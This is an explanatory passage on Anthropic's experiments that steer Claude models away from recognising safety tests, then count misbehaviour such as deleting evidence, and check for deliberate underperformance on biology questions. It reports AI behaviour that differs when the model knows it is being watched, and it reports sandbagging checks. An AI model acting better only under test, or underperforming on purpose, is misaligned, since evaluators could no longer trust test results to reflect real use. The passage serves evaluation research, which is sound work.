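A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Anthropic calls this recognition evaluation awareness, and it matters more as models get better at recognising tests. Anthropic reports that its Claude Sonnet 5 model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models, though with only modest effects on behaviour so far. To find out whether good behaviour depends on this awareness, Anthropic has steered several models away from it and counted how often they misbehave. The sizes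 of these shifts in behaviour do not apply to performance loss, but the reasoning about controls does.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, a report on the model's testing, gives the clearest result. The model faced 100 invented scenarios in which it could do something wrong, such as deleting evidence. Without steering, it never did so, and it mentioned being tested in more than 80% of cases. Steering against some of the vectors for evaluation awareness raised misbehaviour to between 1% and 5%, and at most to 8% or 9%. Ten random sparse-autoencoder features caused no misbehaviour, which Anthropic takes as evidence that a strong disturbance alone does not make the model misbehave.

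The evidence is better for the strongest vectors than for the others. In a sign test on the same 100 scenarios, eight cases of misbehaviour against none would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.008), but three against none would not be (p = 0.25). Anthropic matched the length of the random features to that of the targeted features, but not to that of the vectors it had built from contrasting prompts, whose lengths varied. It also chose the steering strength to make the effects as visible as possible without badly degrading the model, and excluded garbled answers, so the comparison leaves out the most obvious generic damage. Anthropic acknowledges that steering may have weakened the model's reasoning in one of the answers where it misbehaved, and that its vectors may combine evaluation awareness with something directly related to good conduct. Comparison with random features cannot rule out either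 possibility.

Steering Claude Opus 4.5 against evaluation awareness modestly increased its misbehaviour in long simulated conversations designed to provoke it, but steering against random features had similar, smaller effects. Anthropic concluded that some of the increase, though probably not all, came from pushing the model off-distribution. In separate tests of deception and sycophancy, several targeted vectors worsened the scores, but others improved them, and random vectors sometimes changed them by as much. Anthropic therefore judged that evaluation awareness was unlikely to have a severe effect on those tests. Without the random vectors, the worse scores could have been mistaken for evidence that the model was hiding bad behaviour.

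For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic made the controls more demanding by building them in the same way as the targeted vectors, from pairs of sentences such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". These controls carry organised information unrelated to testing or good conduct. Only one of the four vectors for evaluation awareness had a clearly larger effect than the controls in the simulated conversations, where it mainly made the model more willing to help with misuse and follow harmful instructions. That vector came from contrasting a model "undergoing testing" with one "having a conversation". Anthropic notes that considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. If so, the model might recognise misuse the same way in real use, and the steering result would not show that it behaves worse outside tests.

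Anthropic also measured accuracy on practical biology questions, to find out whether the models were deliberately doing badly on questions they considered dangerous. Steering against evaluation awareness, or against refusal, had no significant effect on accuracy in either Opus model. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic used the same steering strength as in the conversations, where random features had changed behaviour. A disturbance can therefore be large enough to change behaviour without measurably reducing accuracy, so a stable benchmark score cannot replace a random control.
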